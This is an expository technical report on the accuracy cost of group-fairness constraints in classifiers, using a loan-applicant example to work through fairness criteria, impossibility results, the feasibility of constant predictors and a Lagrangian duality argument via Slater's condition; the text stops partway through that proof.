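# The accuracy cost of group-fairness constraints on classifiers: feasibility, duality and trade-offs

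## Classifiers, group-fairness criteria and the running example

Banks, employers and courts use classifiers, which are rules that make yes-or-no decisions about people using data about them. A group-fairness constraint requires some statistic of those decisions, such as the share of applicants approved, to be equal or nearly equal across groups such as men and women. These constraints are a central topic of fair machine learning, a field whose usual definitions mostly date from 2009 to 2017. A classifier can always meet the most common constraints, since a rule that gives everybody the same answer meets them. Such a rule is of no use to a bank, though, so the main question is how much accuracy must be lost to meet the constraint, even with the best possible rule.

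### Classifiers, scores and errors

The running example is lending. Each applicant has features X, such as income and credit history, belongs to a group G, and has a true label Y, equal to 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. A classifier uses X, and perhaps also G, to produce a prediction Ŷ of Y, where Ŷ = 1 means approval. Some authors code default as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, warn that this often causes confusion.

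A randomised classifier is a function f(x) with values between 0 and 1, and it predicts "yes" for features x with probability f(x). If f(x) = 0.3, each applicant with those features has a 30% chance of getting the loan. A deterministic classifier is one where f takes only the values 0 and 1, and a constant predictor is one where f has the same value for everyone. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) instead randomises by drawing a classifier from a family, and averaging over the draw also gives a function f with values between 0 and 1. The paper allows such mixtures because they can achieve combinations of accuracy and fairness that no single classifier in the family achieves.

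A classifier is group-aware if it may use G to make decisions and attribute-blind if it may not. Even without G, a model can recover the group from other features, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. *Classification* gives the example of a model predicting a person's gender from retinal photographs with very high accuracy.

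A classifier's error rate is P(Ŷ ≠ Y), the probability of a wrong prediction. The score η(x) is the probability that Y = 1 given what the lender knows about the applicant. Approving an applicant with score η is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability η. The lender therefore minimises error by approving applicants with scores above one half and rejecting those with scores below it; at exactly one half, both decisions are equally likely to be wrong. The resulting error rate is the average over applicants of the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is the lowest any classifier with the same information can achieve.

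This rule assumes that a bad loan and a missed good customer are equally costly. If they are not, the cut-off moves away from one half, and most of the theory still holds with the new cut-off. The rule also assumes that the lender knows η, whereas real lenders estimate it from past data, which adds errors. But a fairness constraint has an accuracy cost even if the lender knows η exactly.

### The running example

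The running example throughout this report is a population of 1,000 loan applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Each applicant has a score of either 0.8 (high) or 0.2 (low). In both groups, 80 of every 100 applicants with a high score would repay.

| Group | High scorers | Low scorers | Would repay | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 200 | 280 | 0.56 |
| B | 150 | 350 | 190 | 0.38 |

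The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. In group A, 240 high scorers and 40 low scorers would repay, so the base rate is 280/500, or 0.56.

With no fairness constraint, the lender approves the 450 high scorers and rejects everyone else. It makes 200 mistakes, an error rate of 0.20, by approving 90 people who default and rejecting 110 who would have repaid. The approval rate is 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B, although the rule uses only the score, not the group. Rejecting everyone would equalise the approval rates at zero but raise the error rate to 0.47, because 470 people would have repaid.

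### Six criteria

In what follows P_A and P_B stand for probabilities within group A and within group B. Demographic parity requires

P_A(Ŷ = 1) = P_B(Ŷ = 1).

Demographic parity requires that both groups be approved at the same rate. It is also called statistical parity, independence or, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes, group fairness. Hardt and colleagues, building on earlier work by Dwork and others, raise two objections to it. First, it can hold while the decisions are much worse for one group. A lender could approve A's 300 high scorers and 300 of B's applicants chosen at random. The approval rates would match at 0.60, but 80% of the approved applicants in A would repay, compared with 38% in B. Second, it rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 56% of A and 38% of B.

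Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in answer to these objections, compares only the people with a positive label:

P_A(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = P_B(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1).

Applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. The probability in the formula is the true positive rate. Equalised odds, from the same paper, adds a second equation for the people who would default:

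P_A(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) = P_B(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0.

Good risks have the same chance of getting a loan in every group, and so do bad risks (y = 0), whose chance of getting a loan is the false positive rate. The crystal-ball lender satisfies both criteria because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group.

Predictive parity turns the conditioning round:

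P_A(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) = P_B(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1).

Predictive parity requires that approved applicants be equally likely to repay, whichever group they come from. Some definitions also require the same equality across groups among rejected applicants.

Calibration within groups is a condition on scores and not on yes-or-no decisions. If S is the number that a scoring system attaches to each person, the condition is

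P_A(Y = 1 | S = s) = P_B(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every value s.

If a score is calibrated within groups, eight in ten people with a score of 0.8 have a positive label in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, argue that without calibration a decision-maker has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a slightly weaker condition: at each score, the rate of positive labels must be the same across groups but need not equal the score. She also shows why calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a calibrated score of 0.6 or 0.9. If most of the approved people in one group have 0.9 and most in the other have 0.6, the two groups' repayment rates will differ.

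The last criterion, accuracy parity, requires

P_A(Ŷ ≠ Y) = P_B(Ŷ ≠ Y).

One criterion requires the classifier to be wrong equally often in both groups. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) point out in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that a perfect predictor meets this criterion even when base rates differ. But it is a coarse measure because it counts both kinds of mistake together, so one group could receive mainly wrongful rejections and the other mainly wrongful approvals.

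The unconstrained rule of the running example passes some of these tests and fails others:

| Approving all high scorers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity, equalised odds) | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate (equalised odds) | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Repayment rate among the approved (predictive parity) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
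| Error rate (accuracy parity) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The scores are calibrated within groups by construction. The lender's rule therefore meets three of the criteria and violates three others.

A dispute of exactly this form took place over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true together, and that the first was in fact a consequence of the second. In the data the reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. For any classifier and any group with base rate p, the following identity holds, with FPR and TPR for the false and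 true positive rates and PPV for the probability in predictive parity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates p, the ratio of FPR to TPR must differ between them, so an imperfect classifier that gives anyone a "yes" cannot equalise both rates. In the running example, PPV is 0.8 in both groups, and FPR is 0.32 times TPR in group A but only 0.15 times TPR in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores that are calibrated within groups. Average scores can be equal across groups both among actual positives and among actual negatives only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. In general, a classifier cannot meet every criterion at once, so the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint depends on which criterion is imposed.

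### The constrained problem and its trade-off curve

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and most work relaxes it. The disparity of a classifier is the difference between the groups in whichever rate the criterion equalises. For demographic parity it is

D(f) = P_A(Ŷ = 1) − P_B(Ŷ = 1),

which equals 0.30 for the unconstrained rule in the example and 0 for rejecting everyone. Equalised odds involves two differences, and Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, take the larger of the two in absolute value. The tolerance ε is the largest disparity that the constraint allows. Some authors, among them Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, also consider the ratio of the two approval rates. In the example that ratio is one half.

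The problem is then to

minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y) over all randomised classifiers f, subject to |D(f)| ≤ ε.

*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) describes the problem under demographic parity as finding the most accurate classifier whose predictions are approximately independent of the group. The problem must also specify whether f may use the group. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) treat both versions in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*. The attribute-blind lender can never do better than the group-aware one, because it chooses from a smaller set of rules.

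For the running example the whole problem fits into two lines. A group-aware classifier that sees only scores and groups consists of four numbers: the approval probabilities a_H and a_L for high and low scorers in group A, and b_H and b_L for those in group B. Starting from the policy of rejecting everyone, each approved high scorer lowers the expected number of mistakes by 0.6 and each approved low scorer raises it by 0.6. This gives

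error = 0.47 − 0.18 a_H + 0.12 a_L − 0.09 b_H + 0.21 b_L,

D = 0.6 a_H + 0.4 a_L − 0.3 b_H − 0.7 b_L.

Both expressions are linear in the four numbers. In general, so are the error rate and the disparities for demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and accuracy parity. Predictive parity and calibration do not have this property. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the conditioning, since the set of people who would repay is fixed in advance, whereas the set of approved people changes with the classifier. Linearity makes it possible to replace the constraint with a penalty, weighted by a multiplier λ, and still recover the constrained optimum.

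The trade-off curve T(ε) gives the lowest error achievable at tolerance ε. The accuracy cost at ε is T(ε) minus the lowest error without any constraint. Chen (2022) calls this difference the excess risk in *A short note on the algorithmic fairness*. In the example, the lowest unconstrained error is 0.20. The accuracy cost of demographic parity is zero at any tolerance of 0.30 or more, and at ε = 0 it is at most 0.27, the accuracy cost of rejecting everyone.

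In general, the curve never rises as ε grows, because a looser constraint only adds classifiers to choose from. Zeng and colleagues proved that the curve is also convex for linear disparities, which means that each further cut in the tolerance lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. To see why, suppose a fair coin decides which of the best classifiers for two different tolerances to apply. The error of this mixture is the average of the two errors, and its disparity is at most the average of the two tolerances. The best classifier at the halfway tolerance must therefore do at least as well as the mixture.

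Published plots with the same name usually show what particular training methods achieved on particular data. In a typical example, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) plots accuracy on the horizontal axis and demographic disparity on the vertical, with one point for each setting of a method's trade-off parameter, so curves nearer the bottom right are better. The curve T is the limit on what any such method can achieve. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates that limit directly from scores and group labels, and proposes it as the benchmark for comparing methods. A method's measured loss of accuracy can exceed the accuracy cost as defined here, because part of the loss may come from the training procedure rather than the constraint.

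## Which fairness constraints a constant predictor satisfies

The trade-off curve has a value at a given tolerance only if at least one classifier meets the constraint there. For demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, one always does. Suppose a lender approves every applicant with the same probability c, whatever the application contains. Then:

- Demographic parity: P_A(Ŷ = 1) = c = P_B(Ŷ = 1).
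- Equal opportunity: P_A(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = c = P_B(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1).
- Equalised odds: P_A(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) = c = P_B(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0.

For a constant predictor, every disparity is exactly zero, so the constraint holds with strict inequality at any tolerance above zero. The zero duality gap relies on this condition.

### Groups, labels and samples

All three lines follow from the fact that a draw with a fixed probability c is independent of everything about the applicant. Therefore P(Ŷ = 1 | E) = c for every event E that has positive probability and does not involve the prediction, regardless of how many groups there are or how the groups are defined.

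The groups may also overlap. Yang and colleagues distinguish constraints that handle race and gender separately, so that each person belongs to several groups, from constraints that treat every combination of race and gender as its own group. A constant predictor satisfies both kinds. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) considers collections of subgroups that may be infinite. Even then, a predictor that always answers yes or always answers no satisfies every constraint, whatever the population.

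An attribute-blind lender can also use a constant predictor, since it uses no features. If there are more than two labels, such as approve, reject and refer to a human, a constant predictor assigns label k to everyone with the same probability q_k, so each group receives label k at the rate q_k.

Approving everyone or rejecting everyone also equalises the observed rates exactly in a finite sample. If c lies strictly between 0 and 1, both groups have the same approval probability, but their observed rates may differ by chance. In either case, a group's rate is undefined when the sample contains nobody to count. For example, if nobody from group B in the sample repaid, B has no true positive rate to compare. This happens more often as the subgroups get smaller.

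Most authors treat this as too obvious to prove. Yang and colleagues put it in a footnote to a proof that replaces fairness constraints with penalties, which works only if some classifier meets the constraints. They note that a trivial constant classifier does so for demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, their name for equal false positive rates. Equalised odds combines equal opportunity and predictive equality, so the same classifier satisfies it too. The paper also covers accuracy parity, but the footnote does not mention it.

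### Constraints that need more care

The table shows which constants meet each constraint when the groups have different base rates.

| Constraint | Constants that meet it | Feasibility if no constant does |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds | All | |
| Accuracy parity | Only the fair coin (c = ½) | |
| Minimum ratio of approval rates | All except always no, where the ratio is 0/0 | |
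| Predictive parity | None | For a group-aware lender, depends on whether the groups' score ranges overlap |
| Calibration within groups (of a score) | None | Always feasible if the score may use the group |
| Floor on true positive rates with a cap on false positive rates | None if the floor is above the cap | Depends on how well the features separate good risks from bad |
| Cap on each group's error rate | Only if the cap is loose | Depends on the lowest achievable error in each group |
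| Different prescribed approval rates for each group | None | Always feasible for a group-aware lender, not always for an attribute-blind one |

Accuracy parity is missing from the footnote for a good reason. Always no is wrong about exactly the people who would repay, so its error rate in each group is the base rate, which in the running example means 0.56 in A and 0.38 in B. A constant with approval probability c has an error rate of p + c(1 − 2p) in a group with base rate p. The difference between the groups is therefore

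(p_A − p_B)(1 − 2c),

which is zero at c = ½. A fair coin is wrong half the time about everyone. Accuracy parity is thus always feasible for randomised classifiers, including those that Yang and colleagues study. A lender restricted to deterministic rules has no such guarantee, although a suitable rule may exist anyway: in the example, approving all high scorers is one.

The best-known ratio rule is the four-fifths rule from American employment law, under which a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). Approving all high scorers in the example gives a ratio of one half and fails. Any constant with c above zero gives a ratio of 1 and passes, but always no gives 0/0. Yang and colleagues also apply the ratio to rejections, so always yes gives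 0/0 as well. In their proof, they rewrite the rule without division, requiring a group's approval rate to be at least δ times the overall approval rate, where δ is the smallest ratio permitted. Always no then passes with equality, since both sides are 0. A constant strictly between 0 and 1 passes with strict inequality whenever δ is below 1, so it is the safer choice for a proof.

A constant predictor that approves anyone violates predictive parity, because the people it approves are a random sample of their group and repay at the group's base rate, 56% in A and 38% in B. Always no approves nobody, so its repayment rate is undefined. Predictive parity is still feasible whenever the two groups' score ranges overlap, because a group-aware lender can choose whom to approve and so bring the repayment rate among a group's approved applicants to any level between that group's lowest and highest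 score. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, prove that if overall performance differs only moderately between groups, the most accurate classifiers under this constraint use a separate cut-off for each group. They also find that if performance differs widely, predictive parity between groups may lead to unfairness within a group.

A constant score cannot be calibrated within both groups, because it would have to equal both base rates, 0.56 and 0.38. Giving each applicant the base rate of their own group is calibrated within groups, but that score is not constant. It is also very crude, since it does not distinguish between applicants in the same group.

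The next three constraints in the table set required levels as well as comparing groups. Suppose a regulator requires a true positive rate of at least 0.6 and a false positive rate of at most 0.2 in both groups. A constant predictor's true and false positive rates both equal c, so no constant predictor can comply. Other classifiers can, since at a false positive rate of 0.2 the example lender can reach a true positive rate of 0.63 in A and 0.67 in B. If the regulator raises the minimum true positive rate to 0.7, no classifier that uses only scores and groups complies in either group. Whether such a constraint is feasible depends on the data, so it has to be checked.

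A cap on each group's error rate can also be feasible when no constant predictor meets it. In the example, a constant's error rate is 0.56 − 0.12c in A and 0.38 + 0.24c in B. The larger of the two is smallest at c = ½, where both are 0.50. Approving all high scorers reduces both error rates to 0.20, the lowest possible. So a cap between 0.20 and 0.50 is feasible although no constant meets it, and a cap below 0.20 is infeasible.

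Some constraints deliberately require different rates for different groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) mentions assistive programmes that over-represent a marginalised group. A group-aware lender can meet any pair of approval rates by approving applicants at random, with a different probability for each group. An attribute-blind lender needs features whose distributions differ between the groups. If the example lender sees only scores, its approval rates can differ by at most 30 percentage points, so it cannot approve 60% of one group and 20% of the other.

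The results so far assume that the lender can choose a constant predictor, but a lender who must pick from a fixed set of trained models may not have one. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* avoids the problem by assuming that the model class contains a constant, and one is easy to add in practice. Even without a constant, some mixture of the available models may be fair. In the example, approving only high scorers gives a disparity of +0.30 and approving only low scorers gives −0.30. Tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between these rules gives everyone a 50% chance of a loan, so the mixture is itself a constant predictor. If every available rule favoured group A, no mixture of them could reach zero disparity.

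### Combining criteria

A constant predictor satisfies several criteria at once, including demographic parity and equalised odds, so those two are always feasible together. The well-known impossibility results concern combinations that include calibration or predictive parity, which constant predictors fail when base rates differ.

The result of Kleinberg and colleagues has a short proof. Under calibration within groups, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Suppose also that people with a positive label have the same average score y in both groups, and that people with a negative label have the same average score x in both. Splitting each group's average into these two parts gives

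p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, or equivalently x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

This equation must hold for both base rates. If the base rates differ, the two equations describe lines with different slopes, which cross only at y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with a positive label then has a score of 1 and everyone with a negative label has a score of 0, so prediction is perfect.

In the example, the slopes are 1.27 for group A and 0.61 for group B. The lender's scores are calibrated. Applicants who would repay have an average score of 0.71 in A and 0.58 in B, while those who would default average 0.36 in A and 0.26 in B. No calibrated score built from the same information can close both gaps between the groups, because scores of 0.8 and 0.2 leave uncertainty about who will repay. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if the base rates were equal, a constant predictor that gave everyone the common base rate as their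 score would satisfy all three conditions.

The identity that Chouldechova applied to COMPAS comes from counting. Approved applicants who would repay make up a share p × TPR of a group, and approved applicants who would default make up a share (1 − p) × FPR, so the odds of repayment among the approved are

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

Suppose the example lender approves 60% of the good risks and 20% of the bad risks in each group, which is possible with the available scores. Equalised odds then holds exactly, but because the base rates differ, so do the repayment rates among those approved. In A, 168 of the 212 people approved repay (79%), compared with 114 of 176 in B (65%). A constant predictor has equal TPR and FPR, so the repayment rates fall to the base rates.

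*Fairness Metrics* points out that equal opportunity is compatible with predictive parity if false positive rates are allowed to differ between groups. The example lender can approve 70% of A's high scorers and 95% of B's. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.60 and a repayment rate of 80% among approved applicants, but the false positive rate is 0.19 in A and 0.09 in B.

Demographic parity and predictive parity can also hold together. Approving the 150 high scorers in each group gives both groups an approval rate of 30% and a repayment rate of 80%. But applicants who would repay then have a 43% chance of a loan in A and a 63% chance in B. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that under both constraints, the groups' true positive rates must be inversely proportional to their base rates, so if the base rates are far apart, one group's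 true positive rate must be very low.

Stricter versions of the criteria conflict in every pair. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) consider three conditions on scores in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Independence requires a score to have the same distribution in both groups, and separation requires this within each true label. Sufficiency requires people with equal scores to have equal chances of a positive label, regardless of group. If base rates differ, no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency, and only perfect prediction satisfies both separation and sufficiency. The lender who approves 150 people in each group avoids the conflict because predictive parity applies only to approved applicants. Among rejected applicants, 46% in A and 20% in B would have repaid, so this lender violates sufficiency.

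When the groups' base rates p_A and p_B differ, a score can satisfy both independence and separation only if it carries no information about the label. For yes-or-no decisions, if the groups share the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by (p_A − p_B)(TPR − FPR). Equal approval rates therefore require TPR = FPR, which holds for any constant predictor.

### What small tolerances allow

These theorems concern exact equality, which few lenders or regulators would insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a score can nearly satisfy their three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. How restrictive this is depends on how much deviation from the exact conditions is allowed.

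Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound that is easy to compute. For yes-or-no decisions, in each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in approval rates + larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR) / |p_A − p_B|.

The left side measures how well the decisions separate good risks from bad. In the example, approving all high scorers gives 0.58 in A and 0.53 in B. Because the base rates differ by 0.18, tolerances of 0.05 for both gaps cap the left side at 0.56, which hardly restricts the lender. Tolerances of 0.01 cap it at 0.11, which makes the decisions nearly worthless. Small tolerances loosen the cap most when the base rates are close.

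Bell and colleagues are more optimistic about practice, arguing that a gap between groups of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be satisfactory, depending on the context. With a small margin of error and a moderate difference in base rates, they find large sets of models that satisfy constraints on false negative rates, false positive rates and predictive parity at the same time. They support the analysis with experiments on five real datasets. They also find that there can be more feasible models when the decision-maker has fewer loans or interview slots to give out.

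The running example suggests one reason for this last finding, which is that the absolute gap shrinks mainly because the lender approves fewer people. With a true positive rate of 0.60 and a repayment rate of 80% in both groups, the false positive rates were 0.10 apart. If the lender approves half as many people in each group, the true positive rates fall to 0.30 and the false positive rates to 0.095 and 0.046, so the gap shrinks to 0.05. But bad risks in A are still about twice as likely to get a loan as bad risks in B.

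Morgan and Pass (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, avoid this problem by measuring gaps as ratios. In their example, a classifier picks 1% of one group at random and nobody from the other, so the difference in rates is only 0.01 but the ratio is infinite. Their version of approximate equalised odds, which they call fair treatment, limits the logarithm of the ratio to ε. They combine it with rational fairness, a condition on a decision-maker, such as a judge, who sees both the classifier's output and the person's group. Rational fairness requires that taking the group into account raise the decision-maker's payoff, measured from 0 to 1, by at most a small amount.

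If the base rates are within ε of each other on the same logarithmic scale, a classifier that ignores its input gives exactly fair treatment, and the decision-maker gains at most 2ε from knowing the group. Conversely, if some classifier achieves fair treatment within ε and rational fairness within ε/5, then either the base rates are within 4ε or the features permit perfect prediction. In the running example, the base rates differ by a factor of 1.47, so no classifier can both keep the two groups' rates within 10% of each other and hold the gain from using the group to 0.019.

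All of these results take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead lets people's behaviour depend on what is at stake for them. A designer can then equalise error rates and reward the two groups differently so that their base rates become equal, which also gives predictive parity. This removes the conflict between the criteria, but it generally requires different stakes for the two groups, which many people would call unfair in itself. Equal stakes can be enough for some distributions of costs, though they may work by distorting incentives.

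### Rankings

The guarantee from constant predictors does not extend to every kind of decision. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) studies recommender systems, such as job platforms that show each user the same offers in a different order. Offers near the top get more attention, or exposure. A user's utility is the exposure of the offers relevant to them, divided by the exposure those offers would get in the best possible order. Utility parity requires average utility to be equal across groups of users, such as women and men. A stricter version requires this equality within each category of offers.

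Taturyan and colleagues observe that constant functions guarantee strict feasibility in classification and can be added to any set of classifiers used to form mixtures. Exposure constraints in ranking have no such guarantee. The closest equivalent to a constant predictor is a random order for everybody, which gives each offer the same expected exposure. But users with many relevant offers then come closer to their best possible order than users with few. If women on the platform typically have more relevant offers than men, identical treatment gives women higher utility. Accuracy parity has the same difficulty, because accuracy also depends on how the decision matches the person. A fair coin solves the problem for accuracy parity, but ranking has no general counterpart to it.

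The paper therefore assumes strict feasibility and gives conditions for checking it. The utility gap of a mixture of ranking policies is the weighted average of their gaps, so a mixture can have no gap only if some policies favour one group and some the other, or if one policy already has no gap. If one policy favours women by 0.04 and another favours men by 0.02, using the first policy a third of the time and the second the rest of the time closes the gap. With several categories, the same set of weights must close the gap for all of them.

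Taturyan and colleagues also set a target level of utility in each category so that a system cannot reach parity by serving both groups badly, which makes the constraints even harder to satisfy. They tested the method on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings, with women and men as the groups, six genres as the categories and 19 policies to mix. When they set the targets at the full utility of their ordinary ranker, the constraints were feasible in 6 of 10 random splits of the users. At 95% of that utility, they were feasible in 9 splits, and at 90% or less, in all 10.

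### Feasible but not necessarily useful

In classification, the guarantee holds for every population, so it gives no information about any particular one. If each group in the running example had 225 high scorers, approving all of them would satisfy demographic parity with no loss of accuracy. If instead everyone in A had a score of 0.8 and everyone in B a score of 0.2, only constant predictors would satisfy it, and the error rate would rise from 0.20 to 0.50. The constraint is feasible in both populations because constant predictors satisfy it. Feasibility establishes that some fair classifier exists, but to learn whether a useful one exists, a lender has to find the most accurate classifier under the constraint.

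## Slater's condition and the zero duality gap

A common way to find the most accurate classifier under a fairness constraint is to replace the constraint with a penalty proportional to the disparity, then minimise the error rate plus the penalty for different penalty weights. Each weight yields a lower bound on the error of any classifier that satisfies the constraint. For randomised classifiers and any tolerance above zero, some weight makes this bound equal to the lowest error achievable under the constraint, because constant predictors have disparity strictly below the tolerance.

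### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The constraint |D(f)| ≤ ε consists of two inequalities, D(f) ≤ ε and −D(f) ≤ ε. Each gets its own multiplier, which is a number that is zero or positive. With err(f) for the error rate P(Ŷ ≠ Y), the Lagrangian is

L(f, λ₁, λ₂) = err(f) + λ₁(D(f) − ε) + λ₂(−D(f) − ε).

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) formulates demographic parity this way for randomised classifiers with several labels, with a pair of multipliers for each label. If a classifier favours group A by more than the tolerance, the first bracket is positive and acts as a penalty. If it stays within the tolerance, the bracket is negative and acts as a reward.

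The dual function g(λ₁, λ₂) is the lowest value of the Lagrangian over all classifiers, fair or not. Suppose f is a fair classifier. Both brackets are then zero or negative, so L(f, λ₁, λ₂) is at most err(f). Since g is the lowest value of L over all classifiers,

g(λ₁, λ₂) ≤ L(f, λ₁, λ₂) ≤ err(f).

This holds for every fair classifier, including the best one, so g(λ₁, λ₂) ≤ T(ε), an inequality called weak duality. The proof assumes nothing about the classifiers, so it holds for neural networks as well as for randomised rules. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that maximise the lower bound, and the duality gap is the difference between T(ε) and that best bound.

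When ε > 0, at least one of the two optimal multipliers is zero, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*. If both were positive, subtracting the smaller from each would leave the terms in D(f) unchanged and raise the bound, because the Lagrangian contains −ε(λ₁ + λ₂). In the running example, maximizing accuracy favours approving more of group A, so only the first inequality matters and a single multiplier λ is enough.

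### The attribute-blind lender

Suppose the example lender sees scores but not groups. It chooses two numbers, the approval probability h for high scorers and l for low scorers, and the earlier formulas become

err = 0.47 − 0.27h + 0.33l,

D = 0.3h − 0.3l.

A tolerance of ε keeps h − l at or below ε/0.3. Raising h and l together leaves the disparity unchanged and increases the error, so the lender sets l = 0 and h = ε/0.3. The lowest error is therefore

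T(ε) = 0.47 − 0.9ε

for tolerances up to 0.30, and 0.20 beyond that. At a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the lender approves one in three high scorers at random. That gives approval rates of 20% in A and 10% in B and an error rate of 0.38.

The penalised problem has the objective

err + λ(D − ε) = 0.47 − ελ − (0.27 − 0.3λ)h + (0.33 − 0.3λ)l.

For a given λ, each of h and l is either 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The table gives the results at ε = 0.1.

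| Multiplier λ | Classifier with the lowest penalised error | Its disparity | Lower bound on T(0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve all high scorers | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Approve all high scorers | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | Reject low scorers; any h is equally good | 0 to 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | Reject everyone | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | Approve only low scorers | −0.30 | 0.32 |

The highest bound is 0.38, which equals the lowest error, so the duality gap is zero. The last row looks odd because the multiplier applies to only one direction of the constraint. At λ = 1.2, favouring group B lowers the Lagrangian so much that the lender minimises it by approving the wrong people.

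### Convexity

The gap closes in this example because the problem is convex. A minimisation problem is convex if any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate, and if the objective and constraint functions at the mixture never exceed the same weighted average of their values at the two candidates. Randomised classifiers meet the first requirement because if f and f′ take values between 0 and 1, so does αf + (1 − α)f′ for any α between 0 and 1.

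They meet the second because the error and the disparity are linear in f. For an attribute-blind classifier under demographic parity,

err(f) = E[η(X)] + E[(1 − 2η(X)) f(X)],

D(f) = E[w(X) f(X)], with w(x) = P(A | x)/P(A) − P(B | x)/P(B).

The weight w(x) is positive for features that are more common in group A and negative for those more common in group B. Equal opportunity, equalised odds and accuracy parity have the same form with different weights, and accuracy parity also has a fixed term.

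Deterministic classifiers fail the first requirement, convexity, because the average of a yes and a no is not a valid deterministic decision. Restricting the choice to these classifiers can reduce accuracy. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only deterministic rules that satisfy demographic parity are always yes and always no. Both have an error rate of 1/2, while a randomised rule satisfies the same constraint with an error rate of 3/8.

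### Slater's theorem and its proof

Slater's condition requires at least one candidate that satisfies every inequality strictly. If the tolerance ε is positive, a constant predictor is such a candidate because its disparity is 0. Slater's theorem then guarantees that the duality gap is zero and that a finite multiplier attains the best bound.

The condition comes from *Lagrange Multipliers Revisited* (Slater, 2014), a reprint of a 1950 discussion paper. Slater takes two functions such that g(x) ≥ 0 whenever f(x) ≥ 0, and asks when there is a constant u ≥ 0 such that u·f(x) ≤ g(x) for every x. In the lending problem, f is the unused tolerance ε − D and g is the excess of a classifier's error over T(ε). Every classifier within the tolerance has an error of at least T(ε), so g ≥ 0 whenever f ≥ 0. If a suitable u exists, then err + u(D − ε) ≥ T(ε) for every classifier, fair or unfair, so the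 penalised problem with multiplier u gives the exact constrained error.

The standard proof finds this constant with a separating hyperplane. Write the fairness inequalities as G₁(f) ≤ 0, …, G_m(f) ≤ 0. Limiting one disparity D to between −ε and ε takes two inequalities, with G₁ = D − ε and G₂ = −D − ε. Let T be the lowest error of any classifier that satisfies all m inequalities.

Let S be the set of points (u₁, …, u_m, t) for which some classifier f has G_i(f) ≤ u_i for every i and err(f) ≤ t. S is convex, since mixing two classifiers averages their constraint values and their errors. It contains no point (0, …, 0, t) with t below T, because a classifier attaining that point would be fair and more accurate than the best fair classifier. These excluded points form a half-line, which is also convex.

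In a space with finitely many dimensions, a hyperplane can always separate two convex sets that do not meet. In this case it supplies weights λ₁, …, λ_m and μ, not all zero, such that

μ·err(f) + λ₁G₁(f) + … + λ_mG_m(f) ≥ μT for every classifier f.

None of the weights is negative, because S contains points with arbitrarily large coordinates and a negative weight would make the left side unbounded below on S.

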